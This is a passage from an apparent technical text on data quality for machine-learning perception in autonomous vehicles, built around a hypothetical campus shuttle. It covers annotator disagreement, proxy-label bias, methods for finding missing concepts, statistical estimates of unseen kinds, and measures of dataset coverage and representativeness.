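The loss is lowest when the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6. If training used only the majority label, the loss would keep falling as that probability approached 1, which would push the model towards a certainty the annotators did not have. A planner can use the 0.6 probability as grounds for slowing down.

Some of the reasons for forcing one answer are practical. An annotation expert told Saeeda and colleagues that consensus is essential. Some disagreement comes only from fatigue or poor training, and there is no reason to teach a model that disagreement. Testing also usually requires a fixed answer. A detector that labels all 60 disputed images "pedestrian" could make anywhere from 0 to 60 errors, depending on how the team breaks the ties. The claim that the shuttle's misclassification rate is at most 2% would mean little for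 such images until someone decided their correct labels.

A quality expert in the same interviews thought unambiguous instructions impossible because images are inherently ambiguous. This recent evidence from practice doesn't settle the matter, because it consists of experienced people's opinions and neither of the two papers compares models trained on merged and unmerged labels. But the opinions can be reconciled by considering why annotators disagree. If they disagree about what "cyclist" means, the team should settle the question, because a label of 0.6 would only pass the team's indecision on to the planner. If they disagree because the image is unclear, the spread of answers is information that the planner can use.

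Resolving disagreements between annotators also works better than putting them to a vote, at least in the retinal-image study described earlier. Whichever labels a team trains on, it should keep each annotator's original answer, since nobody can recover the disagreement from a merged label.

### Consistent labels for the wrong thing

High agreement does not guarantee that a label captures the intended concept. Developers often use a *proxy label*, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case in which the cost of health care served as a proxy for patients' need for care.

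US health systems used the algorithm to find patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted spending were automatically considered for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and their health, which they measured by chronic conditions and readings such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

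The scores looked fair as predictions of cost, since Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But they were poor measures of need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and to patients' relations with doctors as likely reasons. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

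To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and compared the patients each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
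| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted every outcome reasonably well, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Doctors, who could influence enrolment, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

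The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The original choice was understandable, since the programmes exist partly to save money and cost was the usual target across the industry. Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The laboratory results showed the same pattern, which strengthens the finding.

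Annotator disagreement would not have exposed this error, because anyone who adds up the same insurance claims gets the same total, so kappa could have been 1. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would also have accepted cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true of checks against use, but a check against need, with results broken down by race, revealed the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks at the design stage whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

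Giving more information to a model trained on a proxy label can make it worse at predicting what the proxy stands for. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of predicting arrests as a stand-in for crime. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, then of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

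Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in a synthetic version of the health-cost data. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 variables and the other on only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme. Developers rarely have data on the true outcome, so choosing which variables to leave out usually depends on assumptions about it. The researchers suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people, since a group too small to train a model can still be large enough to compare models.

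## Checking whether the set of concepts is complete

Clear rules and well-chosen labels only help with categories someone has already thought of. The shuttle's annotators could agree on every image and still have no label for e-scooters, so the developers also have to search for things nobody has listed, though they can't prove they have found everything. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) describes urban traffic as an open context, in which new classes of road user, new properties and new behaviours can emerge quickly and without notice.

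Developers who claim that a list of concepts is complete therefore have to say what it is complete relative to. The shuttle's list might be complete relative to a written description of the campus, to an expert's knowledge of a fixed set of attributes, or to what the shuttle encountered in its first 40 days. Developers can check each of these narrower claims, and each allows different gaps in the list.

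### Dividing the domain into cases

An ontology of the campus might contain the classes "person" and "bicycle", the relations "rides" and "pushes", and the property "speed". Relations matter because a list of objects cannot express some distinctions a vehicle needs. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A good training set contains all three objects, but it may not contain both relations.

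To divide a domain into cases, developers split each property into ranges that don't overlap and then take every combination. Suppose the shuttle's ontology has four kinds of object, three light levels, three places (road, shared path and crossing) and two degrees of visibility. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 cases, and every object the shuttle meets should fall into exactly one. Data with examples of all 72 would be complete by Wiesbrock and Großmann's definition. Adding e-scooter riders as a fifth kind of object would bring the total to 90 and reveal 18 cases without examples, but nothing in the original 72 shows that this kind is missing. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to methods that describe traffic with predefined tags, because they cannot detect a scenario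 that the tags don't cover.

Published taxonomies make the list less dependent on one team's memory. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing operational design domains, divides them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and subdivides each. A team that worked through the dynamic elements would have to consider which road users share the shuttle's paths, and could record a decision about e-scooters. But a taxonomy for public roads may not include a graduation procession or a ride-on mower.

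Adding concepts to a list does not always improve it. Westhofen and colleagues complain that earlier driving ontologies include no justification for their choice of concepts, such as why a personal mobility device should be separate from a bicycle. The shuttle's developers need to answer that question because an e-scooter is a personal mobility device.

One way to check whether the set of concepts is complete is to apply Wiesbrock and Großmann's version of the uniformity hypothesis for machine learning. It holds that all examples in a case should have the same probability of failure, and that developers should keep dividing a case until they expect this to be true. For example, a team might test 200 encounters with fully visible "pedestrians" on a shared path in daylight and find that the planner badly mispredicts 12 of them. If 11 of the 12 are among the 15 people riding e-scooters, the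 failure rate is 73% for riders and about 0.5% for everyone else, so the case needs dividing. The team would have to measure errors in the predicted path, because a test against the annotators' labels would not reveal the problem.

Someone also has to notice what the failures have in common, which may be a property that no one thought was relevant. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. An ontology that divided people only by height and age would have grouped these people with everyone else.

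### Searching from hazards

Hazard-led methods start with what could go wrong, so there is a reason for including each concept they add. One of them, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. A team applies a set of guide words to each quantity that a process depends on, asking what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. In a vision system, the quantities describe the light, the air, the objects in view and the camera.

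| Guide word | Applied to | What it might turn up on the campus |
|---|---|---|
| More | Speed of a person on a footpath | An e-scooter rider or a skateboarder |
| No | Contrast between a person and the background | Someone in dark clothes beside a hedge at dusk |
| As well as | A person | Someone carrying a ladder that sticks out in front |
| Part of | A bicycle | A front wheel showing from behind a van |
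| Reverse | A cyclist's direction | Someone riding the wrong way along the cycle lane |
| Other than | A human shape | A student in a mascot costume |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands a system gives. The team asks when it would be dangerous for the system to give a command, fail to give it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. It then works out what wrong information could lead the system to do so. For the shuttle, failing to brake is dangerous when someone is about to cross its path. The planner might fail to brake because it predicts walking pace for someone on an e-scooter, so the missing distinction is between people who walk and people who move much faster. Engineers asking the same questions about Uber's software before the Tempe crash could have found its assumption that objects labelled "other" would not move.

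Both methods depend on what the participants can imagine. Westhofen and colleagues reduce this dependence by also using recorded traffic. They define a "criticality phenomenon" as a factor, or combination of factors, associated with increased risk in a traffic scene, and build their ontology from the concepts needed to describe such factors. Analysts use numerical measures, such as the braking a vehicle needs to avoid a collision, to find when the risk rose, and then look for earlier causes. In one of their examples, a kindergarten brings children near the road at pick-up time, and their unpredictable movements can lead to harder braking.

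The shuttle's team could similarly search its recordings for sudden braking and look at who was nearby. This might reveal e-scooters even if nobody had thought to ask about them. But the search can only find things the shuttle has already encountered, and a person still has to recognise the pattern and name it.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, see a wider problem in safety standards that emphasise reducing the risk from identified hazards. Those standards assume that a person is supervising the vehicle. Without a driver to deal with hazards the analysts missed, a vehicle in an open world needs a broader definition of safety.

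### Attribute exploration

Attribute exploration is a more systematic way to question an expert. It comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of objects and their attributes. The method looks for implications A → B, which mean that every object with the attributes in A also has those in B.

The program keeps a table of known examples and a list of implications that the expert has accepted. At each step, it picks an implication that holds for every example in the table but doesn't follow from the accepted ones, and asks the expert whether it is always true. If the expert confirms it, the program adds it to the list. If not, the expert must supply a counterexample, which the program adds to the table. The process ends when no such implications remain.

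A small run on the shuttle uses three attributes: having wheels, having a seat, and being able to keep up 20 kilometres an hour. The table starts with a walker and a bollard, which have none of them, and a cyclist and a car, which have all three.

| Question | Expert's answer |
|---|---|
| Does everything that can keep up 20 km/h have wheels and a seat? | No: an e-scooter has wheels but no seat |
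| Does everything that can keep up 20 km/h have wheels? | Yes |
| Can everything with wheels keep up 20 km/h? | No: a delivery trolley pushed by hand |
| Does everything with a seat have wheels and keep up 20 km/h? | No: a bench |
| Can everything with wheels and a seat keep up 20 km/h? | No: a wheelchair that someone is pushing |

The program stops after five questions. Six of the eight possible combinations of the three attributes now have an example, and the "yes" answer rules out the other two. The first question already showed that the e-scooter has no category of its own. The trolley and the wheelchair don't have one either, so the team has to decide whether the shuttle should treat them differently from a static obstacle or a pedestrian. The bench can stay a static obstacle.

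According to *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021), the method guarantees that every valid implication follows from the accepted ones and that every invalid implication has a counterexample in the table. But this guarantee covers only the attributes the team chose at the start. In *Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions*, Borchmann and Ganter (2015) describe the purpose as classifying all admissible combinations "of a given attribute set". In the shuttle's table, the car and the cyclist have identical rows, so the exploration could finish without anyone discovering a reason to tell them apart.

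The guarantee also requires correct answers, and the expert's one "yes" was wrong. A dog can run at 20 kilometres an hour without wheels or a seat, and a police horse with a saddle has a seat but no wheels. The mistake ruled out both of the remaining combinations, and the program will not return to either. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) points out that the expert has to know the whole attribute set and every possible object, and calls this an impractical limitation. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) describes a variant in which the expert can also answer "unknown", and the result is then complete only with respect to what the expert knows. That would be safer for the shuttle, since an "unknown" leaves a visible gap that a groundskeeper or a security guard might fill.

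To find missing attributes, the team can swap the roles of objects and attributes. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017), which demonstrates attribute exploration on means of transport, recommends this "object exploration" when the expert suspects that attributes are missing. The program might prompt the expert to say whether every attribute of a car is also an attribute of a bicycle. If the expert answers that a car weighs more than a tonne, that becomes a new attribute, and the rows for the car and the bicycle are no longer the same. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each attribute, so the method probably suits a short list of attributes that a hazard analysis has already shown to matter.

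### Estimating what remains unseen

Unlike these methods, a statistical estimate can show how much is still missing, provided someone first goes through a sample of the shuttle's encounters and names each kind of object in detail, such as "person on crutches" or "robot mower". The detector's four labels are too broad for this, because each would appear thousands of times and nothing would look new.

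Let n be the number of encounters and N1 the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be with an unseen kind is N1/n. If the shuttle has had 20,000 encounters and 14 kinds appeared once, the estimate is

N1/n = 14/20,000 = 0.0007

At 500 encounters a day, that is about one new kind every three days.

The formula has an intuitive explanation. If we remove one of the 20,000 encounters at random, its kind will be absent from the other 19,999 only if it is one of the 14 kinds that appeared once, and the chance of that is 14/20,000. According to McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague Good published the analysis in 1953. Over many samples, the average estimate differs from the average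 true value by at most 1/n, which is 0.00005 here.

A single sample can be much further out. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance M0 of meeting an unseen kind satisfies

M0 ≤ N1/n + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 0.065. The upper limit is therefore 0.066, which is 94 times the estimate and would mean 33 encounters with unseen kinds every day. This is above the 2% misclassification rate that the shuttle's safety case allows, so if the detector got every unseen kind wrong, the guarantee would be too weak to support the claim. Reducing the second term to 0.0007, the size of the estimate, would take about 174 million encounters, or some 950 years at 500 a day.

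Later work has produced tighter limits. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compare several, including a guaranteed bound by Favaro and Naulet that uses the total number of kinds in the sample. They also test approximate intervals, which assume that the sample is large enough for the error to follow a standard statistical distribution. If N2 is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice, one approximate 95% interval is

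N1/n ± 1.96 √(N1 + 2N2)/n

Suppose the shuttle met 60 kinds in all, including six that appeared twice.

| Method | Chance that the next encounter is with an unseen kind | Such encounters per day |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | 0.0007 | 0.35 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.0002 to 0.0012 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Favaro and Naulet's guaranteed 95% upper limit | 0.013 | 6.6 |
| McAllester and Schapire's guaranteed 95% upper limit | 0.066 | 33 |

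In Chang and colleagues' simulations, the guaranteed intervals were much wider than the approximate ones and contained the true value nearly 100% of the time, although only 95% was required. So the shuttle's true figure is probably much closer to 0.0007 than to 0.066. But the approximate intervals did badly for some distributions, and nobody knows the distribution of things on a campus. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also reports that no estimator can estimate the unseen share with a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. A safety case should probably give both figures and explain what each assumes.

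### What the estimate assumes

Even the guaranteed limits hold only if each encounter is an independent draw from a world that doesn't change. The shuttle's encounters are not independent, because it drives the same loop all day. If a film crew leaves a camera crane by the path one afternoon, the shuttle may pass it six times, and the crane will count as a kind seen six times instead of once. If this happened with ten kinds, counting repeated passes of the same object as one encounter would raise N1 from 14 to 24 and lower n slightly, so the estimate would be at least 0.0012 instead of 0.0007.

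Chang and colleagues may have found a similar effect in posts on X by the singer Ariana Grande and the television host Jimmy Fallon. They split each person's posts at random into two halves and used one half to predict how many new words would appear in the other. The other half contained more new words than the predicted interval allowed. They suggest that this may be because some people and topics are popular only briefly and so appear in only one post, though their approximation may also have been inaccurate.

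The campus also changes. An estimate from 40 summer days reflects only the kinds of things present on those days and their proportions then, so it can't be used to predict what will be on the paths when term starts.

The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If "person with an umbrella" and "person with a red umbrella" are different kinds, N1 goes up and the data seems less complete. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) makes this choice explicit by replacing the list of kinds with a distance between examples. Its estimate is the share of examples that lie further than a chosen distance from all the others. No formula gives the right distance, but the team can adopt the rule that two examples are different kinds only if the shuttle should treat them differently.

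### Heavy tails

A related calculation shows how rare a kind can be and still be likely to appear in a sample. If a kind makes up a share p of encounters, the chance that n independent encounters all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With 20,000 encounters, this chance is 5% when p is about 1 in 6,700. So the shuttle has at least a 95% chance of having encountered any particular kind that turns up, on average, once every 13 days or more often.

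Roßberg and colleagues turn this idea into a stopping rule for collecting data on motorway traffic. They use a neural network to group driving scenarios into categories, then add an imaginary category whose probability the developers choose. A simulation shows how many scenarios the developers would need to collect before every category, including the imaginary one, had probably appeared. Developers must therefore state how rare a category they are prepared to miss. One weakness is that the network assigns each scenario to the nearest category, however far away it is, so a new kind of scenario can go unnoticed in an existing category.

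A rule like this deals with one rare kind at a time, but the danger may come from thousands of rare kinds together. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, compared two hypothetical cases in which a test fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, the surprises are of 100 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the fleet has met each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers have fixed them all. In the second, the surprises are of 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only 1% of these kinds, and after the developers fix them all, the fleet still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

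A distribution like the second one is heavy-tailed, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely but there are so many that their combined probability is considerable. Koopman argued in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test-driving vehicles and fixing failures alone. Vehicles would also need to detect when they met something new and stay safe while they dealt with it.

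Both fleets would record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but the Good-Turing estimate would differ between the two worlds. In the first, almost every kind of surprise has occurred several times, so the estimate, N1/n, is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are each the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 0.99. Developers lose this information if they record only the number of surprises and not how many are repeats.

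Whether real traffic resembles the second world is an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, but in a later essay he expects heavy tails wherever vehicles operate in an open world. He also writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised there are too many edge cases to catch them all. A shuttle on one fixed loop probably meets less variety than a city taxi, and its developers can check this by counting how many kinds appear only once as the data grow.

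### When to stop searching

The methods fail in different ways, so a team needs more than one of them.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology or published taxonomy | Cases and branches the team overlooked | Anything its vocabulary can't express |
| HAZOP and STPA | Distinctions that change what the system should do | Hazards that nobody in the room imagines |
| Search of risky moments in recordings | Concepts behind actual near misses | Anything the system has not yet met |
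| Attribute exploration | Overlooked combinations of chosen attributes | Missing attributes and the expert's mistakes |
| Good-Turing estimate | How often unseen kinds are likely to turn up | What they are, how dangerous they are, and later changes |

Beginning with hazards makes sense because they show which attributes matter. The team can then use attribute exploration to test combinations of those attributes, and check a published taxonomy for anything it forgot. The recordings provide an independent check. If the experts have no more suggestions but several of the 14 kinds that appeared once are missing from their list, they stopped too early.

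Realistically, developers will have to stop looking before the estimate reaches zero. Koopman asks whether they can catch enough edge cases to accept the remaining risk, which depends on consequences as well as frequency. Suppose that only three of the 14 kinds call for behaviour the shuttle doesn't already have. Counting only those, the estimate is 3/20,000, or about 27 encounters a year. If the university will accept at most one collision with an unlisted kind of thing in ten years, no more than about one in 270 of these encounters can end in a collision. Because the estimate is based on only three kinds, the true number of encounters could easily be twice as high.

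Whether the shuttle can meet that target depends largely on how it treats objects it doesn't recognise. If it slows down and keeps its distance, the developers may be able to stop searching. If it assumes such objects will stay still, as Uber's software did, further searching is unlikely to make the shuttle safe enough, and the developers should change that behaviour first. They could also narrow the operational design domain, for example by not running the shuttle on graduation day.

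When the team decides to stop searching, it should also set conditions for starting again. A new term, a new kind of vehicle for hire or a change to the route would make the old sample less relevant. The team can also check new encounters against the estimate. If nothing has changed, the next 20,000 encounters should include about 14 with kinds that were not in the first 20,000. If there are 40, the team should start searching again.

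## Checking whether the data cover every concept

When the shuttle's developers stop searching for new kinds of thing, they still need to check that their images show each concept on their list in the conditions the shuttle will encounter. For example, a data set can contain thousands of images of e-scooter riders and thousands of images of dark mornings, but none of an e-scooter rider in the dark.

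### Counting combinations

Suppose the developers now record four attributes for every image (the shuttle's numbers are again illustrative).

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Object | Pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooter rider, car, static obstacle |
| Light | Daylight, twilight, dark |
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, rain, fog |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden |

These values make 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 full combinations. Few teams have enough images to fill them all, so many count smaller combinations instead. *t-way combinatorial coverage*, a measure from software testing, is the share of all valid combinations of t values that appear in the data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) writes it as

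CC^t(D) = |D^t| / |U^t|

where D^t is the set of t-way combinations in the data and U^t is the set of valid ones. For pairs, t is 2. The shuttle's four attributes can be paired in six ways, which give 15 + 20 + 15 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 83 pairs of values. If the data contain 71 of them, pairwise coverage is 71/83, or 86%.

The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. Suppose five of the 12 missing pairs involve e-scooter riders, who never appear at twilight, in the dark, in rain, in fog or mostly hidden. The data would contain only half of the riders' ten pairs, compared with 90% of all other pairs.

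Even 100% pairwise coverage is a fairly weak standard. Twenty well-chosen images could contain all 83 pairs and leave 160 of the 180 full combinations without an image. Software testers count pairs because they expect most faults to depend on only one or two conditions, but a detector might fail only on a rider who is partly hidden, in the dark and in the rain. Counting triples would catch more of these gaps, and the shuttle has 201 triples. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, nevertheless anticipates pairwise coverage for machine-learning components.

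### Comparing the data with the campus

Combinatorial coverage gives every valid combination the same importance, including those that rarely or never occur on the campus. Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker adapted it to compare two data sets. Their *set difference combinatorial coverage* is

SDCC^t(B, A) = |B^t \ A^t| / |B^t|

If A is the training data and B is the data seen in operation, the numerator counts the combinations that are in B but not in A. A low value is good, despite the name. A value of 0 means that the training data included every combination seen in operation, and 1 means that they included none of them.

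Suppose that during a week in December the shuttle meets every pair except those with fog. Of the 72 pairs it meets, seven are missing from the training data, so the measure is 7/72, or about 10%. The other five missing pairs all involve fog and won't count until a foggy day, so the team has to repeat the calculation as the seasons change. The measure counts each pair once, whether the shuttle meets it hourly or once a month.

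The team can get the light and weather for each recording from a clock and a weather station. People need to label the objects in a sample of recordings, because the detector's own labels would introduce its mistakes into the measure.

According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Lanus and colleagues used set differences to analyse machine-learning failures and found that a data set with greater coverage led to a better model. However, data sets with greater coverage are often larger too, and size alone can improve a model.

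### What a gap does to a model

*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* comes closer to isolating the effect of a gap because it compared three training sets, each designed to have 504 images. The images showed six kinds of emergency vehicle, and the researchers had listed the vehicles and image conditions that a complete set should contain. One set covered everything listed, another had no tow trucks, and the third had no haze. The researchers trained a YOLOv8 object detector on each set and tested each detector on tow trucks and hazy images.

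| Training set | Precision | Recall | Tow trucks identified | Hazy images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.41 | 0.59 | 15 of 16 | 10 of 15 |
| No tow trucks | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0 of 16 | Not reported |
| No haze | 0.74 | 0.46 | Not reported | 6 of 15 |

Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects it finds. The score of 0 out of 16 was almost inevitable because the model's training data had no examples of the label. Haze was a better test because the third model was trained on examples of every kind of vehicle. But the difference was only four images, with one training run for each set, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the complete set's 20 hazy images may have been too few to make much difference.

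A developer who chose between the models on precision alone would have picked the one trained without haze. Counting the labels revealed the gap immediately, but the researchers had created the gap themselves and already had "haze" on their list.

### How many examples each combination needs

A single image is enough to count a combination as covered, but it says almost nothing about how reliably the detector handles that combination. As with the chance of missing a rare kind of object, the chance that a detector with a true error rate of p gets n independent test images all right is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

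p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So after n trials without an error, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 3/n. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free images, and a single error raises the requirement to about 4,700. The rule applies only to test images and doesn't say how many training images a model needs to learn a combination.

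The shuttle's team would need 540,000 error-free test images to cover all 180 combinations, or 3,000 for each. Rare combinations are especially hard to cover. If one encounter in 5,000 is with a partly hidden e-scooter rider in dark rain, a shuttle with 500 encounters a day will meet one every ten days and take 82 years to collect 3,000. The images also have to be independent, and 3,000 video frames of the same rider are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

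The 95% confidence applies to one combination at a time. If the true error rate were just above 0.1% everywhere, about nine of the 180 combinations would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the team would need about 8,200 error-free images for each, or nearly 1.5 million in total.

Teams therefore have to decide where they need strong evidence. The shuttle's safety case allows a misclassification rate of 2%, which the team can demonstrate with only about 150 error-free images per combination. The team could reserve the 0.1% limit for pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders who are partly or mostly hidden, in rain or fog, at twilight or in the dark. These 24 combinations would need 72,000 images and the other 156 would need 23,400, for a total of 95,400, which is less than a fifth of the original figure. The team should record this choice before running the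 tests. Otherwise, it will be tempted to apply the strict limit only where the detector did well.

The team could also narrow the operational design domain (ODD). Suspending the service in fog would remove 45 of the 180 combinations. The team would then have to know which images belong to the conditions it has dropped. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a formal way to trace links between a data set and an ODD in both directions.

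Someone has to collect images of the remaining combinations. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, treat this as a planning problem in which a team tries to reach the target performance and cover as many of the required conditions as possible while driving as few kilometres as possible. For the shuttle, an hour of filming e-scooter riders on a wet December evening would probably be more useful than another month of summer recordings.

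### Getting the proportions right

A data set can include every combination but in very different proportions from those on the campus. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, lists representativeness, which means having similar proportions, separately from completeness. OASISS, a method that WMG at the University of Warwick developed with the self-driving company Wayve, assesses both.

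The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps, including a completeness step that checks whether the training and test scenarios include both the conditions the system is designed for and those it is likely to meet. A car intended for London needs snowy scenarios even if it is designed to stay out of snow, because it occasionally snows there. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) also excludes snow, but a snow shower could start while the shuttle is halfway round the campus.

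The representativeness step checks whether the scenarios occur in the data about as often as they do where the system will be used. Finally, the developers can argue that the system is safe even though its data fall short of some requirements. This is reasonable because a gap may not matter if the vehicle has another safeguard, but the result then depends on who judges the argument. The university goes too far in its announcement by claiming that the framework will determine whether a system is safe enough, because a model can still learn the wrong rule from adequate data.

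Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, explain that OASISS compares two distributions over categories of operating conditions, one from the scenarios and one from the place of use. They propose measuring the gap with the *total variation distance*, among other measures:

D = ½ Σ_k |π_k − θ_k|

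Here π_k is category k's share of the data, and θ_k is its share in operation. If the shuttle's images are 80% daylight, 15% twilight and 5% dark, but its December encounters are 50%, 25% and 25%, the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.30. This means that the share of some group of conditions is 30 percentage points too high or too low. Here, daylight's share is too high.

Nobody knows the true shares in operation, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine observations with experts' expectations and report a range of distances instead of a single one. In their worked example, which has 1,600 invented scenarios in 32 categories, the range is 0.001 to 0.005. This is surprisingly small, since they deliberately overrepresented difficult conditions. The distance also almost exactly doubles when the weight on the experts' expectations doubles, as it would if the scenarios' own counts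 had also been used as the observations of real roads. In that case, the example would largely compare the data with themselves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that test scenarios and real-world estimates often come from the same limited data, which can conceal biases they share.

Data can cover most of an input's range and still be distributed very differently from what researchers assumed. Stefani and colleagues examined 1.97 million rows of simulation data for each of two neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They divided each input's range into intervals, usually 100. For the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the data fell in about 90% of the intervals. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, although the range extended 2,800 feet either way. The researchers had assumed a much wider spread.

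One measure of the mismatch, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 1.04, more than twice the level the researchers rated a failure. The same data scored "good" on another, Cramér's V. The researchers chose both rating scales themselves, so a team could pass or fail depending on which measure it used. They rejected a third, the chi-squared test, because with so much data it flagged even negligible differences.

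One recommendation is to check the proportions first and the combinations second, because new data change the proportions. The reverse order seems better, because adding images to fill an empty combination can upset proportions that were right, while adding images to correct the proportions never removes a combination.

If e-scooter riders in the dark are rare, a safety test set with realistic proportions will contain too few to measure how well the detector handles them. The team can instead test each important combination with as many images as it needs. It can then estimate the overall error rate on the campus by multiplying each combination's error rate by how often the combination occurs and adding up the results. Training data may need extra examples of rare, dangerous combinations for the same reason.

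### Subclasses that the labels don't show

All these calculations depend on which attributes are recorded. Adding "e-scooter rider" as a category separates riders from pedestrians, but the new category can hide a subclass. If 20 of 1,000 test images of riders show couriers with large delivery boxes on their backs, the detector could get half the couriers wrong and still be within the 2% limit. No table of combinations would show this, because the images have no "delivery box" attribute.

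Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In one of their examples, a model detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients in its data already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model did worse on patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis, and its average performance over all patients concealed this.

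Experts can look for such subclasses by adding finer labels to a test set, but only for distinctions they think of. Reviewers can look for what the model's errors have in common, if there are enough errors to form a pattern. A program can also group images by the model's internal features and compare the groups' error rates, though it may miss a subclass that is spread across several groups.

### Coverage in the model's terms

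A broader objection is that the attributes people choose may have little to do with how the model works. The detector receives only pixels, so light drizzle and a downpour with water on the lens may be very different inputs for it, even though the developers' table puts both under "rain". The difference between "clear" and "cloudy" may not affect the model at all. A team could collect data for all 180 combinations and still leave large gaps among the inputs that the model treats differently.

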